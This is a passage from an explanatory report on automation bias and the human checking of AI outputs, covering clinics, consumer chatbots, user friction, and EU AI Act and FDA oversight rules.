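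Paying a bonus only for correct overrides would stop people from copying the AI, but it could encourage them to reject advice that is much better than their own judgement. Suppose any correct answer earns 3p and a correct override earns 6p more. A reviewer with a 30% chance of being right would earn 2.7p on average by overriding the AI, but only 2.1p by accepting advice with a 70% chance of being right.

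### Clinics

Clinicians often know enough to catch an error but lack the time to look for one. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes selective verification, in which extra checking goes to findings where an error would be most dangerous. In this design, cheap AI models sort the outputs, stronger models examine the doubtful ones, and people review only cases that are high-risk or still unresolved. Without the stronger models, false alarms from the weaker ones could overwhelm staff. The paper proposes a framework and does not report a trial with patients, and it comes partly from a company, healthPrecision.

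Checking only the critical documents carefully could save a lot of time. If a doctor receives 40 AI-drafted documents a day and a careful check takes 4.5 minutes, checking them all carefully takes three hours. Checking five critical ones carefully and glancing at the other 35 for 30 seconds each takes 40 minutes.

Selecting which outputs to check closely could also help the doctor stay attentive. Suppose four of 200 outputs are wrong, and the sorting picks out 20 that include three of the errors. The doctor would only glance at the fourth error, but errors would make up 15% of the outputs checked closely instead of 2%, and the research on rare targets suggests that the doctor would catch a larger share of them.

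A clinic should use more than the AI's draft to decide which outputs are critical. In the patient-message simulation, the reply that mistook ketoacidosis for a stomach bug would have looked routine because it didn't mention the dangerous condition. Sorting by the patient's message, or by fixed categories such as drug doses and sick children, would be more likely to flag that reply for a careful check. Staff should also check a random sample of the outputs classed as routine to find critical ones that were missed.

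None of this works if the hospital fills all the time the AI saves with extra appointments. It has to set aside time for the checks it expects, and it could test whether that time is enough by planting errors in simulated cases.

For the most dangerous findings, a second reader may be worthwhile. If two readers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors will get past both. But if both see the same AI answer first, it may mislead them in the same way, and each may rely on the other to be careful. The second reader should therefore judge the case before seeing either the AI's answer or the first reader's.

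### Consumer assistants

A company that runs a consumer chatbot cannot assume that its users have expertise or that anyone holds those users accountable. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish measures that reduce errors before an answer reaches the user from measures that help the user respond to errors. The first kind is likely to achieve more for the public.

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. If its users catch 4% of the errors, as in the casual setting described earlier, they miss 48. If they caught twice as many, they would miss 46. If the chatbot instead declined to answer the 50 questions it was least sure of, and 20 of the errors were among them, users would miss only about 29.

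If the chatbot abstained in this example, it would also withhold 30 correct answers. Some people use a chatbot because they can't reach a professional, so a bare refusal could leave them without help or send them to a less careful chatbot. Grounding answers in verified documents avoids this problem where such documents exist. Blanchard and colleagues mention both this technique and human review before an answer goes out, which may be practical for questions about a company's refund policy but not for millions of unrelated questions.

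Errors will still get through, so checks need to be specific and easy. For a question about labetalol, a chatbot could tell the user to compare its answer with the dose printed on the pill label. This takes seconds and requires no medical knowledge, unlike following the usual advice to consult a professional. None of the studies here tested such a prompt.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that organisations often post a disclaimer about a system they also advertise as reliable. The advertising can undo the disclaimer by encouraging users to treat the answers as already checked.

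Some clinicians use consumer chatbots at work, so the companies that make them should choose safeguards based on the question as well as the product. Unlike a birthday poem, an answer about a drug dose needs a source and a specific check, whoever asks for it.

### When friction drives people away

People may avoid tools that make them work harder. Participants in Bo and colleagues' study rated the advice as less helpful with any of the three remedies than without one. A home user can easily switch to a chatbot that just gives an answer, and then the more careful design no longer protects them. Clinicians may be unable to choose their tool, but they can click past its warnings, as many in the Kenyan clinics did at first.

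Friction can also lose its effect with repetition. Bo and colleagues suspect that users would learn to ignore a permanent reminder, though their experiment lasted only about ten minutes. They suggest showing reminders only when errors are especially likely. Cabrera and colleagues likewise recommend limiting notes about an AI's weaknesses to common or serious ones. Following this advice requires predicting when the system is likely to be wrong, and users will get no warning about errors it makes with high confidence.

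The objection applies to some remedies more than others. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to a correct answer raised people's rating of how well it was justified from 2.6 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Explanations raised it further, to 5.5, but they also made people agree more with wrong answers. Companies can therefore offer some protection that users like, but they can't learn which features protect users by asking which ones users prefer.

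### Rules that assume people will check

European and American rules both use human checking to help make AI safe. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the same article, the people overseeing these systems should be able to remain aware of automation bias.

These requirements do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, and Out-Law's *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight among them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and set these dates:

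- 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for systems used in eight listed areas
- 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, a group that includes medical devices, as FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* notes

The same law weakened a duty that already applies. Companies that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

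Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan and Skitka's students still made errors after training. Besides telling people to look for errors, companies will have to design systems that make errors easier to find.

In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four legal conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) summarises. One is that the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The latest version is dated 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January.

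The January revision relaxed the 2022 guidance's expectation that software offer more than one recommendation, which had served as a safeguard. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA will now generally not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Doctors must at least choose from a list of options, but they can accept a single recommendation without considering an alternative.

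The FDA still regulates software for time-critical decisions as a device. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* links this to the agency's concern that clinicians over-rely on software, especially when time is short. Cooley objects that the FDA cites only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute to support its concern about automation bias.

Newer experiments with clinicians support the general concern, but laboratory evidence on time pressure is mixed. A stronger argument for the FDA's position is that even a sceptical doctor has no time to check an AI output when they have to act immediately.

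The American condition requires that a professional be able to review a recommendation, but not that they actually do so. A clear written explanation might help software meet this condition, yet in Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people agree more with wrong answers. Regulators could ask developers to test how often clinicians catch the software's errors in realistic use, instead of checking only that the information is on the screen.

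The exemption covers only software that makes recommendations to health professionals. The FDA says its existing policies still apply to device software intended for patients or caregivers, so a developer cannot claim the exemption by relying on patients to check the software's recommendations.
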